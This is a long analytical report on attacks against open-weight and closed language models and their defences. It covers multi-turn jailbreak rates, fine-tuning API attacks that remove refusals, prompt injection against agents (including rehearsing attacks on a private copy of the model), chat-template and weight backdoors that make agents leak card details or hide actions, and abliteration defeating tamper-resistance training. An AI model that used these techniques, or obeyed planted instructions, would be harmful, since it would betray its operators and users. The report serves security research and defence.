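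An auditor could fairly easily separate the effect of the filter from the effect of reasoning by running the weights without a filter, once with reasoning on and once with it off, and then repeating both runs with a filter. The audit covers only two of these four combinations.

The refusal figures are better evidence about the filter. Moonshot's service returned empty answers to most of the harmless requests and to 93.1% of the biology questions in a separate knowledge test. Agarwal attributes these empty answers to the filter. If that is right, moving from Together to Moonshot increased protection against unsafe requests by about 12 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 66 points. An appendix to the audit gives different refusal rates from the main text, so these figures are approximate.

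The filter may not do much to stop someone who wants to misuse Kimi K3, since they can use a host that doesn't have one. The developer of a closed model can filter all use of it, but the developer of an open-weight model can protect only its own service, and people who want to avoid its safeguards are the most likely to leave.

### Businesses that put open models before the public

The filter matters more to a business that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model. The chatbot's users can't choose a different host, and they control only their own messages. A harmful answer from the chatbot is a problem for the business even when the user could have got the answer elsewhere.

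Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models from this point of view. They work at Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, and present the results partly as a case for buying them. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts. They also ran 499 conversations, typically of five to ten turns, in which an attacking model adapted to the replies.

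| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

On average, the success rate rose from 13% with single prompts to 64% over a conversation. Chang and colleagues describe this as a two- to tenfold increase, but the rates for individual models rose by a factor of about 1.7 for Gemma to 8.5 for Phi-4.

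The longer conversations may not explain all of the increase. The harmful goals in the two tests came from different collections, and only the conversations had an attacker that could adapt. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. Chang and colleagues credit Gemma's low rate to Google's focus on safety, but Gemma was also by far the smallest model, with about 1 billion weights. It may sometimes have failed to give a harmful answer because it couldn't follow the conversation.

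Even so, a business should not choose a model on its single-prompt rate. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b had the same rate on single prompts, but Phi-4 failed considerably more often over a conversation. Similarly, a filter that reads one message at a time can miss a harmful request spread over several harmless-looking messages.

The study tested the models without extra protection, so it doesn't measure how often a business's finished chatbot would fail. Chang and colleagues recommend input and output filters, a narrowly defined purpose, rate limits and logs. They also advise against letting the model's output trigger other services if that could affect security. Limiting a chatbot's purpose is probably easier for a business than for a general AI provider. A furniture shop, for example, can block nearly everything that isn't about furniture and annoy very few customers.

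### How well do closed developers' filters work?

Outsiders have both bypassed and praised the filters of the leading closed developers, but much of the detail comes from the developers themselves.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it let FAR.AI test the model's safeguards. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, reports that they protected against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse better than those on earlier OpenAI models. FAR.AI still found a way past all the safeguards that act during a conversation. OpenAI mitigated the problem before release, so the public never had access to a version with that weakness.

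Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with filters that deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. This is meant to leave a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filters reaches only low-risk material. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), testers from the US government, UK AISI and other organisations had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines as one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

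Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower bypass that got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed its export controls after learning of this. Anthropic replied that the bypass had reached only its safety margin, and that every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

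If so, the bypass was a real failure of the filter but added very little risk. The finding about other models matters for judging the harm, but it came from Anthropic, whose product was suspended. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks, and it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. That figure applies only to this known attack and doesn't measure how well the classifier stops new ones. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding. The service passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so users can still get an answer.

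Filters can block a lot of legitimate work. In Agarwal's audit, the filter on Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 757 of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology (59%), some of which students and researchers might have good reasons to ask. A strict filter in one subject also doesn't guarantee protection in others. On StrongREJECT's broader set of harmful requests, the same model scored 0.203, worse than Kimi K3's 0.048.

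Attackers do much better when they adapt to a defence. Chang and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues of 12 published defences. Fixed attacks often had success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. These may not be the filters that companies use, and a company could ban the attacker partway through. But the study is a good reason to distrust a low success rate if it comes only from old prompts.

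Anthropic has started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. The public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would score high on the last three, because it worked in every subject FAR.AI tested, took 15 minutes and was already on social media. Its score on the first depends on what DeepSeek-V4-Pro can do that other available tools can't, which the jailbreak's 100% success rate doesn't measure.

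### Fine-tuning APIs

Customers who can fine-tune a closed model through an API may be able to train away its refusals, which brings back some of the risk of open weights.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* tested fine-tuning attacks through APIs on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosted the Claude model, checked customers' training data for harmful content, but Google's service did not. Harmful training data got past the checks, and the strongest method produced models that gave detailed answers to nearly any harmful request. A training job cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours.

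*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same project, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and an open-weight DeepSeek model before and after fine-tuning. All four refused almost everything at first, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. After fine-tuning, each scored over 80%. The FAR.AI newsletter later reported scores close to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1.

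The closed models did about as badly as the open one, but their developers had more ways to respond. The altered model stays on the provider's servers, so the customer can't post a copy for others to download, and the provider can filter its answers, monitor how the customer uses it, and delete it. Murphy and colleagues argue that a simple output filter would have stopped the attacks they used, and that developers barely seemed to be trying. Fine-tuning removed the model-level safeguard, and the attack succeeded because the system-level safeguard that should have backed it up was missing or too weak.

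They also warn that no known method guarantees safety against more sophisticated fine-tuning. For instance, a customer might train a model to answer in a form that the filter can't read. Providers can reduce the danger by limiting which models customers may fine-tune. At the time, Anthropic offered fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of its generation. All these tests date from 2025, and the companies may have improved their checks since.

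*Jailbreak-Tuning* found that jailbreak prompts that worked better on an unaltered model also tended to work better when the researchers fine-tuned a model to respond to them. The researchers caution that they had few data points. If the pattern holds, an attacker could cheaply find a promising prompt on an unaltered model and then pay for a single training job.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can do everything a self-hoster can, including prefill and abliteration, and the developer's system-level safeguards no longer apply.

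How much this matters depends on where the developer has put its safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5's safeguards include training to decline dangerous requests and classifiers that run outside the model. Someone who stole the weights would therefore have a model as capable as Mythos 5, protected at most by its refusal training.

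Theft is still different from publishing a model. At first only the thief has a copy, and a thief who spent heavily to get it may prefer to keep it secret. Running a model this large would probably also require expensive hardware. If the thief posted the weights online, these differences would mostly disappear, and the public would have a model that its developer never prepared for open release.

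If someone stole a model served through an API, published jailbreaks would matter mainly to people who used the stolen model through someone else's service, as with open-weight models. A thief skilled enough to break into a leading AI company could probably remove the model's refusals directly.

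## What do the results mean for agents built on open models?

An agent built on an open-weight model can do harm because its operator (whoever sets up and runs it) tells it to. It can also do harm because an outsider hijacks it by planting text that it reads while working, in which case the operator is the victim. People call both "agentic" risks, but a jailbreak that matters for one may be irrelevant to the other.

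### Misuse and hijacking

A new jailbreak changes little for a malicious operator who self-hosts an agent, because they can already remove the model's refusals and any limits on the agent's tools and permissions. They may not need to remove the refusals, since GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks.

Someone whose agent could be hijacked wants the protections to work, so they have a reason to install a more robust model, add filters and restrict what the agent can do.

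Refusal training helps little when the planted instruction looks harmless, such as a request to forward a file. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hijacking attacks, ran 19 models through 41,824 attacked tasks. A substantial share of the attacks worked, and the models rarely refused explicitly. Safety classifiers designed for chatbots were also poor at spotting planted text. So we can't use a model's jailbreak success rate to work out how easily an outsider could hijack an agent built on it.

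### From an email to an action

Suppose an office uses an assistant built on an open-weight model, and a worker asks it to summarise the morning's email. One email is a newsletter from a sandwich shop, and its small print includes an instruction for AI assistants to invite the whole department to lunch there.

| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The newsletter reaches the inbox | A spam filter |
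| 2 | The assistant opens it, and the text enters the model's input | A rule that the assistant reads only mail from known senders |
| 3 | The model treats the line as an instruction | Training to rank the user's instructions above text from tools; a filter that looks for planted instructions |
| 4 | The model writes a request to send 40 invitations | Nothing, but the request has no effect by itself |
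| 5 | The program around the model checks the request | **Permissions**: the assistant may read email but not send invitations |
| 6 | The program asks the worker to confirm | **Approval**: the worker says no |
| 7 | The calendar sends the invitations | Nothing, though the worker can cancel the lunch |

A hijacking test of the model alone covers only steps 3 and 4. Limiting the agent's permissions works even if the model obeys the line completely. Summarising email doesn't require sending invitations, so the office loses nothing by withholding that permission. Requiring a person's approval is less reliable, because someone who confirms thirty requests a day may confirm this one without reading it.

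Permissions help less when the harmful action resembles the task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. Text in a fake marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An assistant that sorts mail probably needs permission to mark messages as read, and few people would want to approve each change. Leaving an email out of a summary requires no permission.

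Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. In this scenario, an ordinary program could list every new email below the assistant's summary. The planted text could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't hide the email.

### Which results carry over to hijacking?

The sandwich shop controls only one email, not the weights that the office's assistant loads or the assistant's system prompt, tools or permissions. We can therefore tell that many jailbreak results don't apply here just by checking what each attack requires.

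| What the attack requires | Can the outsider supply it? | Does the result carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | No, because the office's program controls the start of the answer | No |
| Abliteration or fine-tuning | No, unless the office downloads a copy that the outsider altered | No |
| Noise added inside the running program | No | No |
| A prompt typed as the user | Only as text inside an email, page or file | Unknown until someone tests it there |
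| Text that the agent reads | Yes | Possibly, if the office's set-up is close enough to the tested one |

The near-100% success rate that Struppek and colleagues reported for prefill therefore doesn't tell us how easily an outsider could hijack the office's assistant.

Jailbreak results from prompts typed as the user are harder to apply to agents. An outsider can optimise a string on a downloaded copy of the model and paste it into an email, but the model may give text from an email less weight than the user's own message. The attacker's goal is also harder to reach. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that a chatbot jailbreak succeeds if the model gives any useful answer to the request, while an agent hijacking often requires a particular tool call with precise arguments. For example, the attacker might need the agent to send an invitation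 to a specific department.

### Rehearsing on an identical copy

An outsider usually gets little feedback. The sandwich shop sends its newsletter and may never learn what the assistant did with it. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which automates writing planted text, assumes that a realistic attacker can't watch the victim's agent and has to prepare on surrogate models and tasks. If the victim uses an open-weight model and the outsider knows which one, the surrogate model can be an exact copy.

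Attacks can succeed much more often when attackers can practise on the target. *ObliInjection* (2025) reports a 24.0% success rate against the closed model GPT-4o when the attack had no access to GPT-4o's API. With access, and with five other models to practise on, the rate was 95.2%. CAISI saw a similar effect with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when CAISI developed attacks specifically for it.

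Both examples involve closed models, so attackers don't need public weights for this kind of practice. Anyone with an account can build a similar agent on a closed model and attack it. But the provider can notice the attempts and change the model before the real attack, whereas practice on a downloaded copy is private and the copy doesn't change.

An outside attacker may gain more from running an open model privately than from seeing its weights. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that a search that needs no access to the weights consistently did better against agents than a gradient-based search, which does need it.

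By a rough calculation, rehearsing on a private copy of the model could raise an outsider's chance of success from 5% for a single untested draft to about 50%. Suppose 5% of the outsider's drafts work, close to the 4.8% success rate against the open-weight model Kimi K2 in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Testing 100 drafts on the copy would then find about five that work. Successful attacks don't always work twice, even on the same model, but for several models in the competition at least half of them did. If that holds here and the office's assistant has exactly the same set-up as the test, a draft that worked once has about a 50% chance of working again. The outsider can improve on this by testing the five drafts repeatedly and sending the most reliable one.

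The weak point in this plan is that the outsider doesn't know the office's system prompt, which tools the assistant has, or which other emails it will read at the same time. If differences between the outsider's test set-up and the office's make four out of five working drafts fail, the chance of success drops from 50% to 10%. *Learning to Inject* also found that when its planted text had to work across different tasks and goals, the agents became worse at the user's own task, which might make a victim suspicious.

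The guessing is much easier when an office uses a popular agent program with its default settings, because the outsider can install the same program. Offices with the same model and settings also share the same weaknesses, so one well-tested email could work on many of them.

### Do hijacking attacks transfer between models?

Dziemian and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on this. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

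The participants saw the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. A real outsider would know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks in which the attacker gets one chance to plant text. They add that even a low rate matters for agents that read thousands of outside documents a day.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models.

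| Attacks that had worked on | Rerun on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Each of the other models | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Each of the other models | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% to 5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open-weight) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open-weight) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open-weight) | More vulnerable models | 25% to 64% |

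Attacks transferred well from robust models to vulnerable ones but poorly in the other direction. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for a weaker model. The top row is based on only 44 attacks. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

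This evidence suggests that attacks developed on Qwen3 VL would transfer poorly to an agent that runs Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. An agent running an open-weight model is at greater risk, because an outsider can take an attack developed on a robust closed model and refine it on a private copy of the agent's model.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* also found that gradient-based attacks built on an open model did not transfer to leading models. It attributes this more to differences between model families than to size. However, it tested transfer from only one small model, Qwen3-4B. It is unclear whether such attacks will still fail to transfer as open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

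More capable models aren't reliably harder to hijack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a difficult science test, but attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. Across all models in the competition, the correlation between ability and robustness was weak and not statistically significant. *INFUSE* also found that greater capability alone did not make models robust. Operators therefore can't assume that the newest open-weight model is the safest choice for an agent.

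### CAISI's hijacking tests of GLM-5.2

Older open-weight models did badly in the US government's hijacking tests. In 2025, NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

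GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI ran it as an agent in a simulated workspace with artificial emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tested 31 public hijacking attacks with four attacker tasks through each of these three channels. For every model, task and channel, it chose the attack that worked best on a development set, then measured how well that attack worked on separate test scenarios. Using separate scenarios avoids counting an attack that only got lucky on the development set, and it imitates an outsider who rehearses before attacking.

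None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in the test scenarios. An office that uses it therefore has some protection against people who copy attacks from the internet, though the result covers only four attacker tasks.

CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. This is closer to what an outsider with a downloaded copy could do. The search tested one candidate attack at a time, and CAISI tracked the success rate of the best attack found so far. Over five independent runs, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

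The search covered only one attacker task and one channel, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. The five runs show how much the search results vary by chance, but not whether the models would rank the same on another task.

As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the closed models had system-level safeguards, so filters could explain some of the difference between them and the open-weight models. The Gray Swan competition's organisers asked providers to turn such filters off, and Claude and GPT models were still generally harder to hijack than the open-weight models. This suggests that training accounts for at least part of the gap, although the competition used earlier models.

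Operators of open-weight models can add their own protections. Strengthening the agent's instructions was the most effective single defence that *INFUSE* tested. Its effect on ordinary work varied between models, so an operator would have to check that the agent can still do its job.

An office that chooses an uncensored copy of GLM-5.2 for an innocent reason can't assume that the copy resists planted text as well as the original does.

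### Altered chat templates

An outsider gets much more control if the operator downloads a file that the outsider has altered. Parts of the file other than the weights can also cause trouble. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who changes only the chat template and leaves the weights alone.

This is possible because a chat template is a small program that runs every time the model receives a message. Volunteers share compressed versions of models, most commonly in a format that puts the weights and the template in one file. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million such files.

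Fogel and colleagues made templates that behaved normally until a user's request met a chosen condition. The template then gave the model a hidden instruction with the authority of a system message. They tested 18 models from seven families. When the condition was met, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In a separate test, the models inserted a link chosen by the attacker 67% to 90% of the time on average, depending on how the link was disguised. When the condition was not met, the models worked almost exactly as before.

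The attack also worked on agents. In one benchmark, the agents carried out the attacker's task in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B, 69% with gpt-oss-20b and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen often focused on the user's task or used up its token budget while still reasoning, so its lower rate doesn't seem to reflect better safety.

In a small demonstration with a mock shop, a web-browsing agent sent the buyer's card details to the attacker in all four trials that met the condition and in none of the three that didn't. In another demonstration, a coding agent added the attacker's code to a web application without telling the developer.

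Defences against planted text did little, because the hidden instruction doesn't arrive in an email or web page. Marking off outside text, for example, had no measurable effect. Fogel and colleagues state that the attack bypassed every defence they tested. One defence did reduce its success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent could then no longer complete any of its ordinary tasks.

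The study doesn't show that anyone has used this attack outside a test. The researchers uploaded altered files to Hugging Face, whose security scans didn't flag them, and later removed the files. A real attacker would also have to persuade people to download an altered file, and the victim's requests would have to meet the hidden condition.

A template is also readable text, so a careful operator can compare it with the developer's official version. Fogel and colleagues warn that doing this across a whole platform would cause many false alarms, because companies often customise templates for good reasons. An office checking one download would only have to read a few extra lines if there were a false alarm. Checking the common templates centrally may also be manageable, since the 1.8 million files contained only 3,130 different templates. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging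 Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper was published.

### Altered weights

Changes to the weights are harder to inspect, because nobody can read a model's behaviour from a list of numbers. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* reports mixed results from attempts to plant hidden behaviour in 18 models from 14 architecture families.

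The clearest success was with Phi-2, a small model with about 2.8 billion weights. Changing about 0.0002% of them made the model produce a short fixed word in response to a trigger, and the process took five and a half minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. Eight prompts are far too few to show that the model behaved normally in general, but a quick check like this would have missed the change.

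A fixed word is harmless, so for agents it matters more whether an altered model can produce a complete tool request. GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B did so, three of the ten models for which the study compares short and longer outputs. Phi-2 did not, even with many more steps than the short word needed. The models had different triggers and settings, so a failure doesn't mean a model is immune.

The study did not show any of these requests being carried out. In the office example, the altered model reaches step 4, where it writes the request for invitations. Whether anyone receives an invitation depends on how the program reads the request and what it allows the assistant to do. In the experiment with altered templates, the browsing agent did send the data.

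When the researcher rounded the weights to four-bit precision, roughly what people do to fit a model on a laptop, none of the tested models still produced the full planted output. This test only simulated compression, and an attacker who planned for compression might do better. Still, the result suggests that altered templates suit the compressed files that volunteers share, while altered weights may be a greater danger to people who download full-size models.

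Backdoors are hard to detect without a trusted original for comparison. The study's scanner labelled four of five altered files as backdoored, but it marked the fifth and all 17 clean files as suspicious. An operator who rejected every suspicious file would therefore reject all the clean ones. Even with the original, unusual weight changes don't prove bad intent, because the same kind of check also flagged a harmless fine-tuned model.

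Downloading from the developer and checking the file's hash avoids much of this trouble. If the office still installs an altered copy, its spam filter won't help, because the instruction is already inside the file. The assistant might try to send invitations whenever someone mentions lunch. The permission check and the request for approval would still work, because they run outside the model.

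## When is an attack with full access the right test of a defence?

Researchers need attacks with full access to a model when a developer claims that a safeguard will keep working after release, because only a tester with the same access as a self-hoster can check that claim. Tampering with a model can also help evaluators estimate how badly it might behave under jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. Researchers can learn little from these attacks about hijacking by outsiders, and the attacks usually give a self-hosting misuser nothing new.

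### Defences meant to survive release

Ordinary refusal training rarely survives changes to the weights. Tamper-resistant training is supposed to produce a model that stays safe, or stops being useful, when someone fine-tunes it for harm. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes two such methods, TAR and SEAM.

TAR rehearses the attack during training. It simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how strongly the altered model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and adjusts the original weights to weaken that preference. If θ is the original weights, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and L is a penalty for preferring harmful answers, TAR minimises the average of

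L(attack(θ))

over many simulated attacks. A second penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary answers.

SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the model's error on the training examples. Let g_h be the gradient of the error on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the error on ordinary ones. A small step of size η on the harmful examples changes the error on ordinary ones by about

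−η (g_h · g_b).

SEAM trains the model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary examples, g_h and g_b, point in opposite directions. The product g_h · g_b is then negative, so each step of harmful fine-tuning increases the model's error on ordinary examples.

Both methods assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. An attacker who gets harmful answers another way never triggers SEAM's damage, and TAR hasn't trained the model to resist that attack.

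### Small changes to the test

These defences can fail even against fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined published defences, including TAR, and found that evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. Whether a fine-tuning attack worked could depend on details as small as the random seed or the training software.

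An attacker can rerun a failed attack with a new seed for very little money. The attacker needs only one run that works and can keep the model it produces, so the average result over many seeds understates the danger.

Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between developers' results and those of outside testers. Papers on new defences often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attacked the defences, the best of them withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one step usually processes several examples. At eight examples per step, 300 steps would use 2,400 examples.

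Qi and colleagues recommend that researchers limit their claims to a narrow, well-defined threat model. For example, a developer could say that a model resists a particular kind of fine-tuning up to a certain number of steps. That would be more useful than calling the model "tamper-resistant", which could lead a policymaker to think it also resists abliteration.

### Attacks without fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against abliteration and prefill, two attacks that don't involve fine-tuning. They applied each defence to Llama 3.1 8B and used three sets of harmful requests, with a language model as the judge.

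| Test set | Defence | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None added | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None added | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
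| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration on two of the three test sets, while TAR did better. The prefill attack used a single generic text, so its weak results don't mean that prefill attacks are weak in general. Struppek and colleagues got far higher success rates on other models with 23 kinds of prefill.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, which reports the same two attacks on the same three test sets, summarises the effect as a rise from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. The range is wide partly because the defences differ. In Kuo and colleagues' results, the 16% comes from a model with 1 billion weights that had TAR. Not every model started under 10%, since the larger model with TAR complied with 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack.

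The abliteration figures are also higher because each request had many chances to succeed. Kuo and colleagues edited the 8-billion-weight model in up to 96 ways and counted a request as a success if any of the edited models answered it. They also tested an attacker who tries fewer edits, using separate requests to choose the most promising ones in advance.

| Defence | Edits used | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
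|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 1 | 58% | 84% | 8% |
| SEAM | 5 | 69% | 95% | 90% |
| TAR | 1 | 6% | 30% | 40% |
| TAR | 5 | 14% | 47% | 56% |

Against SEAM, a single well-chosen edit was enough on two test sets, and five edits were enough on all of them. Against TAR, one edit raised the attack's success rate on BeaverTails by only 1 percentage point, which means much of the effect there came from trying many edits.

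The reported results leave TAR's strength unclear. The paper gives a success rate for the full search on HarmBench of 33% in one place and 77% in another. In a separate experiment on BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded on 83% of requests to a TAR-defended Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 26% in the main experiment.

TAR also did a lot of damage to the model's general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, the model scored 68.0% with no added defence, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore come from a general loss of ability. Abliteration changed these scores by no more than 1.5 points, so removing the refusals took away very little of the model's knowledge.

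*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar failure on three other models, the largest with 9 billion weights. They included a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard and SafeLM, whose developers built safety into its original training. All three gave substantially more harmful answers when attackers either combined a malicious system prompt with prefill or suppressed refusals inside the model.

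### The cheapest way around a defence

Kuo and colleagues also built ART, a defence against abliteration that trains the model on simulated versions of it, much as TAR does with fine-tuning. The table shows how often each attack then succeeded on BeaverTails requests to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
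| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART did not protect against fine-tuning, which its training did not include. Combining it with TAR helped against both attacks, but someone running the model themselves can choose whichever attack works better. The relevant figure for the combined defence is therefore 67% rather than 43%.

The same reasoning applies to cost. Suppose fine-tuning a model to stop refusing costs $50 and abliterating it costs $5. If a new defence raises the price of fine-tuning to $5,000 but doesn't affect abliteration, the attacker still pays $5. A paper that tested only fine-tuning could truthfully report a hundredfold increase in the cost of fine-tuning.

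Casper and colleagues note that with enough fine-tuning and data, anyone can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only increase the resources needed. A tester should therefore look for the attack that works with the fewest resources. Abliteration and prefill are good tests because they are old and need few resources, so a real attacker would probably try them first.

### Can tampering predict jailbreaks nobody has tried?

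Jailbreak prompts, like CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, give only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Tampering with the model might give an estimate of the upper bound.

Let P be the highest success rate that any prompt could achieve. Let T be the highest rate available to an attacker who can write any prompt and also change the model. This attacker could always leave the model alone and use the best prompt, so

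T ≥ P.

If we knew T, we could be sure that no future prompt would do better. But researchers can measure only t, the success rate of the tampering methods they have tried, and t may be lower than T or even lower than P. We need experiments to test whether t is usually high enough to serve as a ceiling.

Che and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They attacked models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a finished model. Five of their methods work through the input and six tamper with the model. The success of the tampering attacks helped predict the success of input attacks that hadn't been used to make the prediction, and tended to give a conservative estimate of it.

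This supports using tampering to estimate the worst case, but it doesn't guarantee that the estimate is an upper bound. Researchers already knew about the input attacks left out of the prediction, and a future one could exploit a different weakness. Models that have gone through unlearning may also behave differently from models trained only to refuse.

Testing only one tampering method can give too low an estimate. In FAR.AI's prefill study, an evaluator who tried only abliteration could have underestimated what prefill would do, though the prefill attacks had many more tries per request. Evaluators should use several kinds of tampering, take the highest result, and allow as many tries as a determined attacker would make.

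### When is the estimate too pessimistic?

A tampering test can greatly overstate the danger of a model that a company serves, because customers can't edit the weights and may also face filters and bans. The result is still useful for planning because it estimates what would happen if those protections failed completely or someone stole the weights.

Fine-tuning results can also overstate what prompts could do, because fine-tuning can teach a model something new. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on the last chapter of a detective novel it has never seen, and it then names the murderer. The model learned the name from the fine-tuning, so no jailbreak would have worked before, unless the prompt itself contained the answer.

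Evaluators can separate the two effects by fine-tuning on some facts and asking about others. Suppose a developer tries to remove the names of the murderers in 100 unrelated novels from a model. An evaluator fine-tunes the model on the names from 50 of the novels and then asks about the other 50. If the model can now name most of those murderers, the information must have been in the model already, because the first 50 names contain no clues to the rest.

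Deeb and Roger (2024) used a test like this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* After unlearning, they fine-tuned models on some of the facts and tested them on different ones. The models recovered 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy, so most of the supposedly removed knowledge was still in the weights.

### Hiding knowledge and never teaching it

If refusal training and unlearning mostly hide knowledge, a developer who wants a safeguard to survive release could try keeping the knowledge out from the start by filtering the text the model learns from.

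*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this approach. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what existing defences added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

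According to Casper and colleagues, the filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents. O'Brien and Casper worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent assessment.

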